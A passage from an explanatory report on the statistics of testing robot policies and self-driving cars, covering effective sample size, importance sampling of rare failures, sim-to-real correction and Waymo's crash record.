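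A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures. If 3,300 clean episodes were all independent, the zero-failure formula would give a bound of 0.09%. In the worst case, where each scenario always ends the same way, there are only 66 independent observations and the bound is 4.4%, so a cautious tester would report both bounds.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes to the robot itself affect VLAs. The study used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and disturbed the robot in 11 ways, such as shifting a camera, miscalibrating the arm or wearing down the gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. Every condition included ten tasks with 50 fixed starting arrangements each, for a total of 500 episodes.

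At the middle severity, eight VLAs succeeded in 76.7% of 168,000 episodes. Cui and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 76.5% to 76.9% by treating every episode as independent. When they treated tasks as the independent units instead, the interval was about twelve times as wide, from 74.2% to 78.9%.

The wider interval is what a tester would get from roughly 1,240 independent episodes. The 168,000 episodes came from just 40 tasks, or 4,200 per task, which implies a ρ of about 0.03. ρ is this low partly because each task's episodes mix eight VLAs and many disturbances. Even so, the effective sample size has nearly reached its ceiling of 40/ρ, so more episodes of the same tasks would hardly narrow the interval.

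The choice of unit also affects rankings. The VLA π0.5 had the highest success rate on LIBERO's set of long tasks, but it came first in only 65% of resamples, each made up of ten tasks drawn at random with replacement from that set.

### Running the same test again

Results can also change when a policy faces the same scenes a second time. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their safety test ten times for each of six VLAs. Their method searches for situations in which a policy does harm. It records the gripper's path in an ordinary scene, puts an object such as a knife or a wine bottle near that path and runs the policy. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object closer and tries again, up to ten times. In one scene, a robot that should have moved a bowl instead picked up the knife on the bowl's rim.

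The test has 135 scenes in ten groups. In a group of 35 scenes, between 94% and 100% of OpenVLA's episodes were unsafe in every run. In a group of three scenes, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. Most of that spread is due to the size of the group. With three scenes, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and at the average rate of 27%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 26 points, compared with the measured 34. The published 95% interval for this group, 5% to 48%, describes variation between runs of the same three scenes, so it gives little information about how OpenVLA would perform in a fourth scene.

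Small groups also have a large effect on the headline results. Four of the ten groups have only three scenes each, but the overall average weights every group equally, so these 12 scenes determine 40% of it. On that average, 65% of OpenVLA's episodes were unsafe, compared with 91% for its more capable successor, OpenVLA-OFT. Zhang and colleagues suggest, from comparisons like this, that stronger policies may be easier to lead into unsafe behaviour. If every scene counts equally, however, the rates are about 87% and 93%, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to about 6.

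In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, by contrast, the strongest policy was also the safest. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding in *RedVLA*, because the search there puts the hazard where a competent robot will go, and a policy too weak to get there won't touch it.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the policy. Many recent policies use diffusion or a closely related method. They start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement, so the same camera image can lead to different actions. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*. The simulated robot had to move an object from a cabinet to a counter in five fixed scenes, and only the policy's random numbers varied. They repeated the experiment ten times with two saved versions of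 the policy, from different points in its training.

| Version | Trials per experiment | Average success rate | Lowest and highest of ten experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | 38.2% | 34% and 42% |
| Earlier | 500 | 38.4% | 37% and 39.6% |
| Later | 50 | 20.6% | 12% and 28% |
| Later | 500 | 21.2% | 19.6% and 22.6% |

With 50 trials, the later version could appear more than twice as good in one experiment as in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that more trials cannot fully remove this randomness, but in their results, ten times as many trials narrowed the range from 16 points to 3.

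The five scenes are a bigger problem than the random numbers. If the earlier version had a 38% chance of success in every trial, results from 50 trials would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, but the measured value was 2.2. The results varied so little because success depended mostly on the scene, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.9. The 500 trials in these five scenes therefore provide only as much evidence about other kitchens as five or six independent trials.

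The team compared policies using fixed random numbers and paired the results scene by scene, which makes the comparison more precise. But a safety test should let the random numbers vary, because a robot in use draws new ones all the time, and some may cause a collision that others don't.

### Conditions the test never varies

A tester who avoids all these errors still learns only about the conditions tested. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined how narrow those conditions are in LIBERO's ten tasks of picking up a named object. Each task has 50 standard starting arrangements. In six tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. LIBERO's training demonstrations start within 5 millimetres of the same positions.

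The team, led by Japan's AIST research institute, moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and left everything else in place. It tried five new positions per task and ran 60 episodes at each, using three seeds for each of 20 starting arrangements. Because a failure might only mean that the move had made the task impossible, the team kept the 27 of 50 positions at which a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time.

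| Policy | Standard starting arrangements | Moved object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

The result held on 45 further positions that the team had not used before, where the two policies differed by 67.6 percentage points (95% interval 64.8 to 70.4). Running the standard test for longer would not have revealed the problem. Even 10,000 standard episodes, enough to measure X-VLA's success rate to within 0.3 points, would not show that it falls to 22% when the object is moved a few centimetres.

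Ide and colleagues varied two other conditions that testers often leave unchanged, one of which was the wording of the instruction. Adding two irrelevant words to the end lowered the success rate of one version of SmolVLA, a small VLA, by 76 points and that of another by 32. A similar test with randomly chosen words changed the success rates of six other VLAs by at most 4.5 points on average. *ForesightSafety-VLA* reports that ordinary rewording does little harm, but it tested this on only 10 of its 66 scenarios and on five policies, none of them SmolVLA.

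The other condition was the execution horizon, the number of planned actions that the robot carries out before it takes a new observation. Shortening it to ten actions raised the standard scores of five of six VLAs by 3 to 24 points. For π0.5, it also cut the gap between standard and moved positions from 45.5 to 8.7 points. In another simulator, however, X-VLA did better with a longer horizon, succeeding in 0% of episodes with a horizon of 5 and 94% with a horizon of 30. A developer who changes this setting after a safety test has in effect changed the policy and needs to test it again.

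Hardware conditions matter just as much. When Cui and colleagues moved the main camera about 20 degrees around the workspace and slightly nearer or farther away, the average success rate fell from 93% to 45%. Bumping into a camera stand could easily cause such a shift.

These are all success rates. Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 for unsafe events. The ones they were looking for occurred in 0.5% of episodes in ordinary scenes, but in 93% once the search had found a bad place for the hazard. Neither figure is the rate in a real kitchen, where a knife sometimes lies next to a bowl. To estimate that rate, a tester has to know how often dangerous arrangements occur and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling.

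### Unsafe events in successful episodes

BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of simulated household chores that can last several minutes. Each episode is scored only on its final state, by the share of sub-goals that are true, such as "the kettle is in the cabinet". Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, describe an episode in which a robot put three appliances into a cabinet and failed to close the door. The episode scored 0.75, although the robot had dropped one of the appliances on the way.

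Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the policy that won the benchmark's 2025 competition, ten for each of 50 tasks. Failed grasps were the most common problem, but collisions were also frequent. In almost all collisions, the robot hit something other than the object it was handling, usually furniture or a container, even though the rooms were not very cluttered.

Rasouli and colleagues propose two stricter scores. The first gives no credit for a sub-goal if the robot dropped the object or left something like a mug tipped by more than 30 degrees. Under that rule, the cabinet episode earns 0.5. The second adds sub-goals for objects the robot uses along the way. In their example, a robot that satisfied four of six sub-goals but dropped a chopping board scores 0.63, compared with 0.75 if it had not dropped the board.

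These scores are better at exposing careless behaviour, but they don't give a failure rate. A robot can make up for a dropped knife by putting away more groceries. The scores also don't cover objects outside the task description, so a robot that knocks over a lamp may lose no points.

The same team also found that others may be unable to reproduce a score. When it reran the winning policy with the published weights and seeds, the results differed from the official ones by more than 27% on three tasks. The researchers suspect that small differences in how the simulator renders light and shadow caused the gap. Chance probably contributed too, since each task had only ten trials.

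A final score also hides near misses. In one successful episode from *ForesightSafety-VLA*, a robot lifted a pot but spent 62% of the episode too close to a hazard or in violation of a limit. It crossed a forbidden boundary only briefly but was dangerously close to the heat for about 40% of the episode. A small change in the pot's position could have caused a burn.

### What to count

The sample size to report depends on what the claim covers. If the claim is about something that stayed the same in every episode, the sample size is one, no matter how many episodes the tester ran.

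| The claim covers | The tester has to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This policy in these exact scenes | Episodes | 500 trials of GR00T N1.5 |
| Other rooms or layouts | Different scenes | The five scenes behind those trials |
| Other chores | Different tasks | LIBERO-RIG's 40 tasks |
| Other things to handle | Different objects | Mugs of many shapes, not one mug 50 times |
| Retrained versions of the policy | Training runs | Three per set of demonstrations in the AIST study |

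Developers easily overlook training runs, because a company normally sells and tests one finished policy. The test results do not carry over to the next version. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual tasks. On one task, its standard score stayed at 100%, but its success rate with the object in new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, averaged over the training runs. A developer who repeated only the standard test would have missed this drop.

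RoboLab, a benchmark that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, built at Nvidia, is a useful case for working out what a test plan covers. It consists of 120 pick-and-place tasks with household objects. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes of each task, 12,000 in total, and sees no safety failure. Several different claims follow:

- For any one task chosen in advance, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0% per episode.
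- For all 120 tasks at once, with 95% confidence that every bound holds, it is 7.5%.
- For the average over these 120 tasks, it is 0.025%.
- For new tasks, the tester has 120 observations, not 12,000. At most 2.5% of tasks would produce a failure in a test of 100 episodes, provided that the 120 were a random sample of what people will ask the robot to do.

The last condition doesn't hold, because the developers chose the tasks by hand to cover skills such as counting, stacking and recognising colours. All four claims also assume that the 100 episodes of a task differ in the ways that matter. RoboLab can vary the lighting, background, camera position and object positions. If a tester leaves these fixed, the 100 episodes may measure little beyond the policy's own randomness.

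For a claim about new tasks, the tester would do better to run more tasks with fewer episodes of each. If ρ is 0.2, running 100 episodes of each of 120 tasks gives an effective sample size of 577, while running ten episodes of each of 1,200 tasks gives about 4,290. Creating that many tasks is now practical in simulation, since RoboLab uses a language model to write new scenes and tasks and automatically checks that the objects are stable and fit where they should go. The results would apply to the kinds of task that the language model tends to write, which may not be the kinds that people give their robots.

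The tester should also base the bound only on episodes that reached the dangerous part of the task. When the benchmark appeared, the best available policy, π0.5, completed 28% of the tasks and the weakest completed 3.4%. In some failed episodes, the arm never touched an object.

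## Sampling rare failures and combining simulated with real trials

Simulated trials can cover thousands of different scenes and still produce very few failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, on simulated ground with bumps and dips. It failed in about one in 2,800 trials (3.6 × 10^-4). The team counted a failure if the robot fell, hit something hard with its body or a thigh, got stuck or ran out of time, so the rate includes failures that would not injure anyone.

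A single failure gives only a very rough idea of the rate. The random variation in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so a tester needs around 100 failures to know the rate to within 20%. For the Go2, that takes 280,000 trials. A simulator can run that many, but on hardware, at 14.8 trials an hour, they would take more than two years of continuous work.

### Weighting dangerous conditions

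Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weights the results back to their real frequency. Let p(x) be the share of real use in which condition x occurs, and q(x) its share of the test. Each trial in condition x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

If f is 1 for a trial with a failure and 0 for any other trial, the estimated failure rate after N trials is

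(1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) · fᵢ.

This estimate is correct on average. Suppose the robot fails in a share r(x) of trials in condition x. The condition makes up q(x) of the test, so on average it adds q(x) · w(x) · r(x) to the estimate. Since w(x) = p(x)/q(x), this equals p(x) · r(x), which is what the condition contributes to the real failure rate. The cancellation works only if the test includes every condition in which the robot might fail in real use.

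Suppose a glass stands beside the cup in 2% of the arm's real cup-to-tray jobs. The failure rates below are invented, and the tester would not know them.

| Condition | Share of real use | Failure rate | Share of test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glass | 98% | 0.01% | 50% | 1.96 |
| Glass beside the cup | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.04 |

The real failure rate is 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 20%, or 0.41%. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the glass would be there about 20 times and the arm would collide about four times. In 1,000 trials split evenly between glass and no glass, the arm would collide about 100 times, nearly always with the glass present. If all 100 collisions did involve the glass, the estimate would be 100 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.4%. The even split reduces the standard error from 0.20 to 0.06 percentage points, and ordinary sampling would need about 12 times as many trials to match that.

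The upper confidence bound does not improve in the same way. Four collisions in 1,000 ordinary trials give a bound of 0.9%. A simple method for the split test, which bounds each condition separately at 97.5% confidence and adds the two results, gives 1.2%. The bound is higher because the tester ran only 500 trials without the glass, and 500 collision-free trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6% in conditions that make up 98% of real use. Importance sampling therefore helps most when the tester already has good reason to believe the ordinary conditions are safe.

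The best split depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal share of trials for each condition is proportional to its real-world frequency times the square root of its failure rate. For the cup test, this would put the glass in 48% of trials, so an even split is nearly ideal.

Their survey also describes ways to approach the ideal without knowing the rates. In the cross-entropy method, a tester runs a batch of trials, picks out the most dangerous ones (typically 1–20%), shifts the test towards similar conditions and repeats. Another approach uses earlier versions of the policy, which fail more often, to learn where failures occur. This assumes that the finished policy fails in related ways. Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester might estimate how often the arm comes within 10 centimetres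 of the glass, how often it then comes within 3 centimetres, and how often it then touches the glass. If each step has a probability of 10%, the collision rate is 0.1%, but the tester only has to observe events that each happen about one time in ten.

He and colleagues trained a small network to score the risk of each bump or dip, then tested the Go2 mostly on ground with high scores. They compared the original controller with an improved one in about 120,000 matched trials. In 681 of them, the original failed and the improved one succeeded. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about 43 failures of the original controller in the same number of trials. After weighting to correct for the focus on risky ground, the failure rate was 3.58 × 10^-4 for the original and 1.47 × 10^-4 for the improved version. The improved version was therefore safer on average, but it failed in 335 trials where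 the original succeeded.

### How weighted estimates go wrong

Weighting the results cannot correct for a condition that the tester left out. If nobody thought to test a wet cup, the estimate will omit all collisions caused by wet cups, and repeating the test will not reveal the omission. Adaptive methods can also miss failures, because a method that has found one way to make the robot fail tends to keep testing it. That is enough for someone who only wants an example of a failure, but an estimate of the failure rate may then omit other types. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that efficient estimation often requires a test distribution with several peaks, one for each type of failure.

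If the tester includes a condition too rarely, a single failure under that condition can distort the estimate. Suppose 99% of the cup trials had the glass present. Each trial without it would have a weight of 98, and one collision in the ten or so such trials would add 9.8 percentage points to the estimate. Although the estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions, a team that runs the test once would probably see no such collision and get a rate that is slightly too low, with a small chance of getting one that is far too high.

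Extreme weights are particularly likely in long trials. The Go2 test chose new ground at each step, so the weight of a trial was the product of the weights of its steps. Over 30 steps, a weight of 1.2 per step multiplies to 237, and a weight of 0.8 per step shrinks to about 0.001. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write that existing methods do not scale to systems with long sequences of decisions and many possible states. Their method, described in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, makes the test distribution depend on the system's current state. It gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four simulated systems.

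The assumed real-world frequencies can also be wrong. If a glass stands beside the cup in 6% of jobs instead of 2%, the true failure rate is about 1.2%, three times the estimate. More trials would not reveal the error, because the frequency has to come from records of how people use the robot, which a new product does not have.

### Fifty weighted trials on a physical arm

He and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI, also used importance sampling on hardware. An AgileX Piper arm controlled by the VLA π0.5 had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. Again, any failed task counted as a failure, whether or not anything dangerous happened.

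The team retrained the policy in two ways, each with 100 additional demonstrations. One version learned from randomly chosen scenes, and the other, the specialist, learned mostly from scenes that a small network classified as risky. The team had trained this 321-weight network on 99 labelled trials to predict failure from the positions of the banana and the plate. In the combined systems, the same network used the first camera image to choose between the original policy and a retrained one.

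For the test, the team selected 50 scenes, again favouring risky ones, and ran the policies in the same scenes. It calculated the combined systems' results from these recorded trials, which is reasonable because the choice of policy depends only on the first image. The network assigned 42 scenes to the retrained policy and eight to the original.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
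|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22–16.72% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 18.05% | 9.43–28.25% |
| Original and random-scene version combined | 8.53% | 4.59–13.12% |
| Specialist alone | 6.05% | 1.83–11.93% |
| Original and specialist combined | 3.72% | 1.31–6.63% |

The main comparison is between the two combined systems, at 3.72% and 8.53%, a difference of 4.81 percentage points (interval 0.00 to 9.90). The specialist's training probably helped, but the data are compatible with almost no difference.

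Unequal weights make 50 trials worth fewer than 50. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size calculated from the weights:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of trials when all the weights are equal, and falls close to one when one weight is much larger than the rest. For the banana test it was 12.44, about a quarter of the trials.

An upper limit of 6.63% seems very low for so little data. Twelve ordinary trials without a failure would give an upper limit of 22%, and an interval as narrow as the one reported would take about 190. The narrow interval is partly justified, because the effective sample size depends on the weights of all the scenes, whereas the estimated failure rate depends only on the weights of scenes in which the robot failed. If the robot failed mainly in risky scenes, which have small weights, the estimate can be more precise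 than would be expected from an effective sample size of 12.44.

The rest comes from the team's use of the bootstrap to calculate the interval. This method repeatedly draws 50 trials, with replacement, from the 50 observed ones and recalculates the estimate. If the robot succeeded in every scene with a large weight, it also succeeds there in every redraw, so the interval does not account for possible failures in those scenes. A single failure in a scene with a weight of 5 would add ten percentage points to the estimate, which makes the 6.63% a poor basis for a safety claim.

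He and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise. Their intervals omit uncertainty about the network and about the threshold for choosing a policy, and they note that the pool of test scenes may not match real use. They state that the results are not a safety certification for places with people.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Many simulation tools search for failures without estimating how often they occur in real use. Corso and colleagues also describe an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure. Developers can use the result to decide which problem to fix first, but many less likely failures may together be more common than the most likely one.

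In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) used simulation to search for the conditions in which a Franka Panda robot arm, controlled by a conventional program, stops working reliably. Kim first ran 10,000 trials spread evenly over eight properties, including the friction and mass of the object and the number of obstacles. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials concentrated on ranges in which the arm had succeeded 30–70% of the time, always including at least one obstacle and using heavy, slippery objects more often.

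The arm succeeded in 33.3% of the first set, 63.9% of the second and 48.6% of both together. The controller was the same throughout, and only the mix of conditions changed. None of these figures is the success rate in a factory, because Kim did not weight the trials by how often a factory handles each kind of object.

The search does show the conditions in which the arm often fails. Kim fitted an equation for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time. It gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. An engineer could use a rubber-coated gripper or limit the mass of the objects.

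However, a search for task failures may miss the conditions that cause harm. When objects were slippery, the arm most often failed by running out of time. At friction above about 0.77, collisions were the most common failure, because the arm gripped objects more firmly and then hit obstacles. Kim's second set put extra trials at friction below 0.3. A safety team would have to define the boundary by collisions rather than task failures.

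Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, search for failures too, but use the results to estimate a rate. A viable initial set is a collection of starting conditions from which a system should meet its requirements. Engineers often derive such a set from a simplified model, so it may include starting conditions that fail in a more accurate one. The method estimates how often this happens, in four steps:

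1. A statistical model learns where failures occur, mostly from trials near the suspected boundary between failure and success.
2. The software draws a simple shape around the failures.
3. A chosen share of the test, α, comes from inside that shape. The rest comes from the ordinary distribution of starting conditions.
4. The software weights the results and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate.

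The ordinary trials in the third step protect against missed failures and extreme weights. Every starting condition is at least 1 − α times as common in the test as it ordinarily is, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If α is 15%, the largest possible weight is 1.18.

The Clopper-Pearson method does not apply to weighted trials, so Dietrich and colleagues derive another bound. If W is the largest possible weight, V the variance of the weighted results and β the permitted chance of error, the upper bound is

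estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

One test used a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples and a permitted error of one in a million, the bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from unweighted trials. The actual rate, estimated from 100 million samples, was about 1.37%. The shape missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the test samples came from the ordinary distribution.

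This method suits large simulations better than small tests. If no trial ends in a failure, the bound at 95% confidence is about 8.6 × W/N, compared with 3/N for unweighted trials. With α at 15%, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 1,010 trials without a failure, compared with 299 unweighted trials. The method would not give a useful bound for a test like the one with the banana. When He and colleagues selected training scenes for that task, they drew 10% of them evenly from the pool, which limits the weights to 10. If the same limit applied to the 50 test trials, the last term of the bound alone would exceed 100%.

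### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

These estimates describe the simulated robot. Running more simulated trials reduces the error due to chance but not the bias from the sim-to-real gap. For example, if the simulator makes the gripper's pads too sticky, a million runs will give a precise failure rate for a gripper with those pads, which may differ from the real gripper's failure rate.

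Simulators model contact poorly, and most injuries involve contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that simulators solve the equations for touching bodies only approximately, so a simulated finger can sink into the object it holds. The forces also change abruptly when contact begins or ends. A simulated impact may therefore poorly predict the force on a real person's hand.

Results may not carry over even from one simulator to another. After Kim trained GR00T N1.6 on LIBERO's tasks, it succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO trials. In ROBOGATE's 68 scenes, which run in a different simulator, it never succeeded, while the conventional program succeeded every time. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the objects and layouts also differed, and a faulty connection between the model and the new simulator might have contributed. GR00T had no collisions in the 68 scenes, but it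 missed the object every time and so never carried one. Kim has not yet checked the results on a physical robot but plans 500 trials to do so.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that measures the gap between simulated and real results. SureSim runs the policy in many simulated scenes and repeats a small random selection of them on hardware. It then corrects the simulated result by the average difference between simulation and hardware in the repeated scenes.

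Suppose there are n scenes with both a real score Y and a simulated score f, and N scenes with only a simulated score. The estimate of the real average is

(average of f over all n + N scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes).

In one experiment, a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate was tested on the same task with other objects. On 60 objects, its average score was 0.246 in real trials and 0.188 in simulation, where 1 means complete success. The simulation therefore underestimated the real average by 0.058. The simulated average over these and 700 more simulated objects was 0.175, and adding 0.058 gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

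The method allows for an inaccurate simulator, but it assumes that all the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution, that the team picks the hardware scenes from them at random, and that scores lie between fixed limits. The second assumption is easy to break, because teams are tempted to choose scenes that are simple to set up. The experiments met the first assumption only approximately, because the team had about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the additional simulated objects from a separate digital collection. In a test of π0, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the objects with a physical counterpart and 0.772 for the others. This gap may be due to chance, but if the two collections really differ, the correction carries that difference into the estimate.

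### When simulated trials save hardware trials

How much simulation reduces the number of hardware trials needed depends on how well the simulator predicts the real result in each scene. If Y is the real score, f is the simulated score and n is the number of hardware trials, the variance of the estimated average is Var(Y)/n with hardware trials alone and Var(Y − f)/n with unlimited simulation added. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less from scene to scene than the real score does.

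Badithela and colleagues ran three hardware experiments on a Franka Panda, each with 60 paired scenes.

| Experiment | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four object positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

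In the tomato experiment, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. A test on hardware alone would have needed roughly 80 objects instead of 60 to get an interval this narrow. Each object took five hardware runs, so the saving was about 100 runs. The variances suggest that simulation could have saved almost half the hardware trials, but making the interval valid for small samples uses up part of this gain.

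More simulation helps only up to a point. In the experiment with four positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulated scenes, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. Improving the match within each pair is then more useful. To do this, the team gave the real and simulated policies the same random numbers and averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different object positions. Even so, a real trial repeated from the same starting position can end differently, and no simulator can predict that variation.

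With the three easier positions, simulation would have made the estimate worse. The policy's average score was 0.983 on hardware, so there was very little variation for the simulator to predict. The simulator gave lower scores in some scenes, but not the scenes where the real robot had trouble. Subtracting one set of scores from the other therefore added noise and doubled the variance.

### Average performance and rare harms

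Safety tests usually resemble the third experiment because nothing harmful happens in most trials, so the real results are nearly all the same. Badithela and colleagues measured average progress on a task, and their 20–25% saving does not imply a similar saving for rare collisions.

To apply the method to collisions, let Y be 1 if the real robot collides in a scene and f be 1 if the simulated robot does. When collisions are rare, Var(Y) is close to the real collision rate, and Var(Y − f) is close to the share of scenes in which the two disagree. Simulation then helps only if disagreements are rarer than real collisions, that is, if more than half of the simulated collisions also happen on the real robot in the same scene. A simulator that predicts the overall collision rate perfectly can still fail to meet this condition if its collisions happen in different scenes from the real ones.

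The tester also has to verify that the simulated and real robots agree, and 60 pairs are too few when harm is rare. Suppose a very large simulation gives a collision rate of 0.01%, and neither robot collides in any of the 60 pairs. Despite this perfect agreement, the real robot could still collide in up to 4.9% of scenes where the simulated one does not. Sixty collision-free hardware trials without a simulator would give the same bound.

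Simulation is more useful when harm is common. If the real robot collides in 12 of 60 scenes, hardware trials alone give an upper bound of about 30% on its collision rate. If the simulator predicted all 12 collisions and its own collision rate over many scenes is 20%, the bound falls to about 25%. A developer improving an early version of a policy may find the tighter bound worthwhile.

Choosing hardware scenes deliberately can improve an estimate of average performance when only a few trials are possible. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating on scenes in which the simulator is likely to be wrong. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests a related idea without a simulator, selecting up to 100 hardware trials by camera viewpoint, table height and object position to estimate a policy's performance over a fixed set of conditions.

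For rare harms, a team could take the scenes in which the simulated robot collided and run them on the physical robot. This would show whether those collisions are real, and each confirmed one would give the developers something to fix. But it provides no evidence about collisions that happen only on the physical robot, for example because the simulator leaves out a loose cable. Those occur in scenes that look safe in simulation, which probably make up most of real use. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator misses collisions in fewer than 1% of scenes, the team needs 299 paired trials, drawn at random from real use, with no missed collisions.

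## Evidence from robots and vehicles in operation

Robots and vehicles in operation encounter conditions as often as they actually occur, so their safety records don't depend on a simulator or on reweighting test results. However, it is difficult to collect enough operating data. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any learned controller. Their record shows how much operating data can establish about safety, and how much harder it is to bound the rate of deaths than the rate of injuries.

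### The RAND calculation

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. The rule of three, applied to miles instead of trials, gives 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

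Cars exactly as safe as the average human driver would have about three deaths over that distance, so they would have only a 5% chance of passing. Showing that cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the RAND figure for cars with a death rate 20% below the human one as about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, the cars would be expected to have 43 deaths, compared with 54 at the human rate, and would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement.

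### What robotaxi mileage can resolve

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below were calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes with | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
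| A serious injury or death | About 50 | 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 371 | 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 863 | 156 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |

An update in September 2026 extended Waymo's record to 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026) counts the mileage through the end of June and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

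These data are enough to show that Waymo's vehicles have fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers, at least on average over all cities. Waymo had three such crashes in 220.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 3.5 per 100 million miles, compared with 23 for human drivers. The data are not conclusive for every city. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about eight, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. It also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the 5.4 million miles there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

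Waymo has driven too few miles to show with statistical significance whether its death rate differs from that of human drivers, so it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the RAND threshold. One death would raise the threshold to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

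For some types of crash, it is hard to detect a difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's cars had 8 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 11 for human drivers, which is not a statistically significant difference. Injuries in rear-end crashes were 48% lower than for human drivers, compared with 96% lower at intersections.

### How fair the comparison is

Robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact, whereas human crash rates come from police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects the human injury crash rate for this. Without the correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons are probably slightly biased against its cars.

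Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the rate of all crashes involving a robotaxi with the first figure would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles empty. Having no passengers to injure on those miles lowers the injury figures somewhat, but it can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. Remote staff also advise the cars in difficult situations, so the safety record reflects both the cars and the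 staff. A company that copied the software without the staff could not rely on that record.

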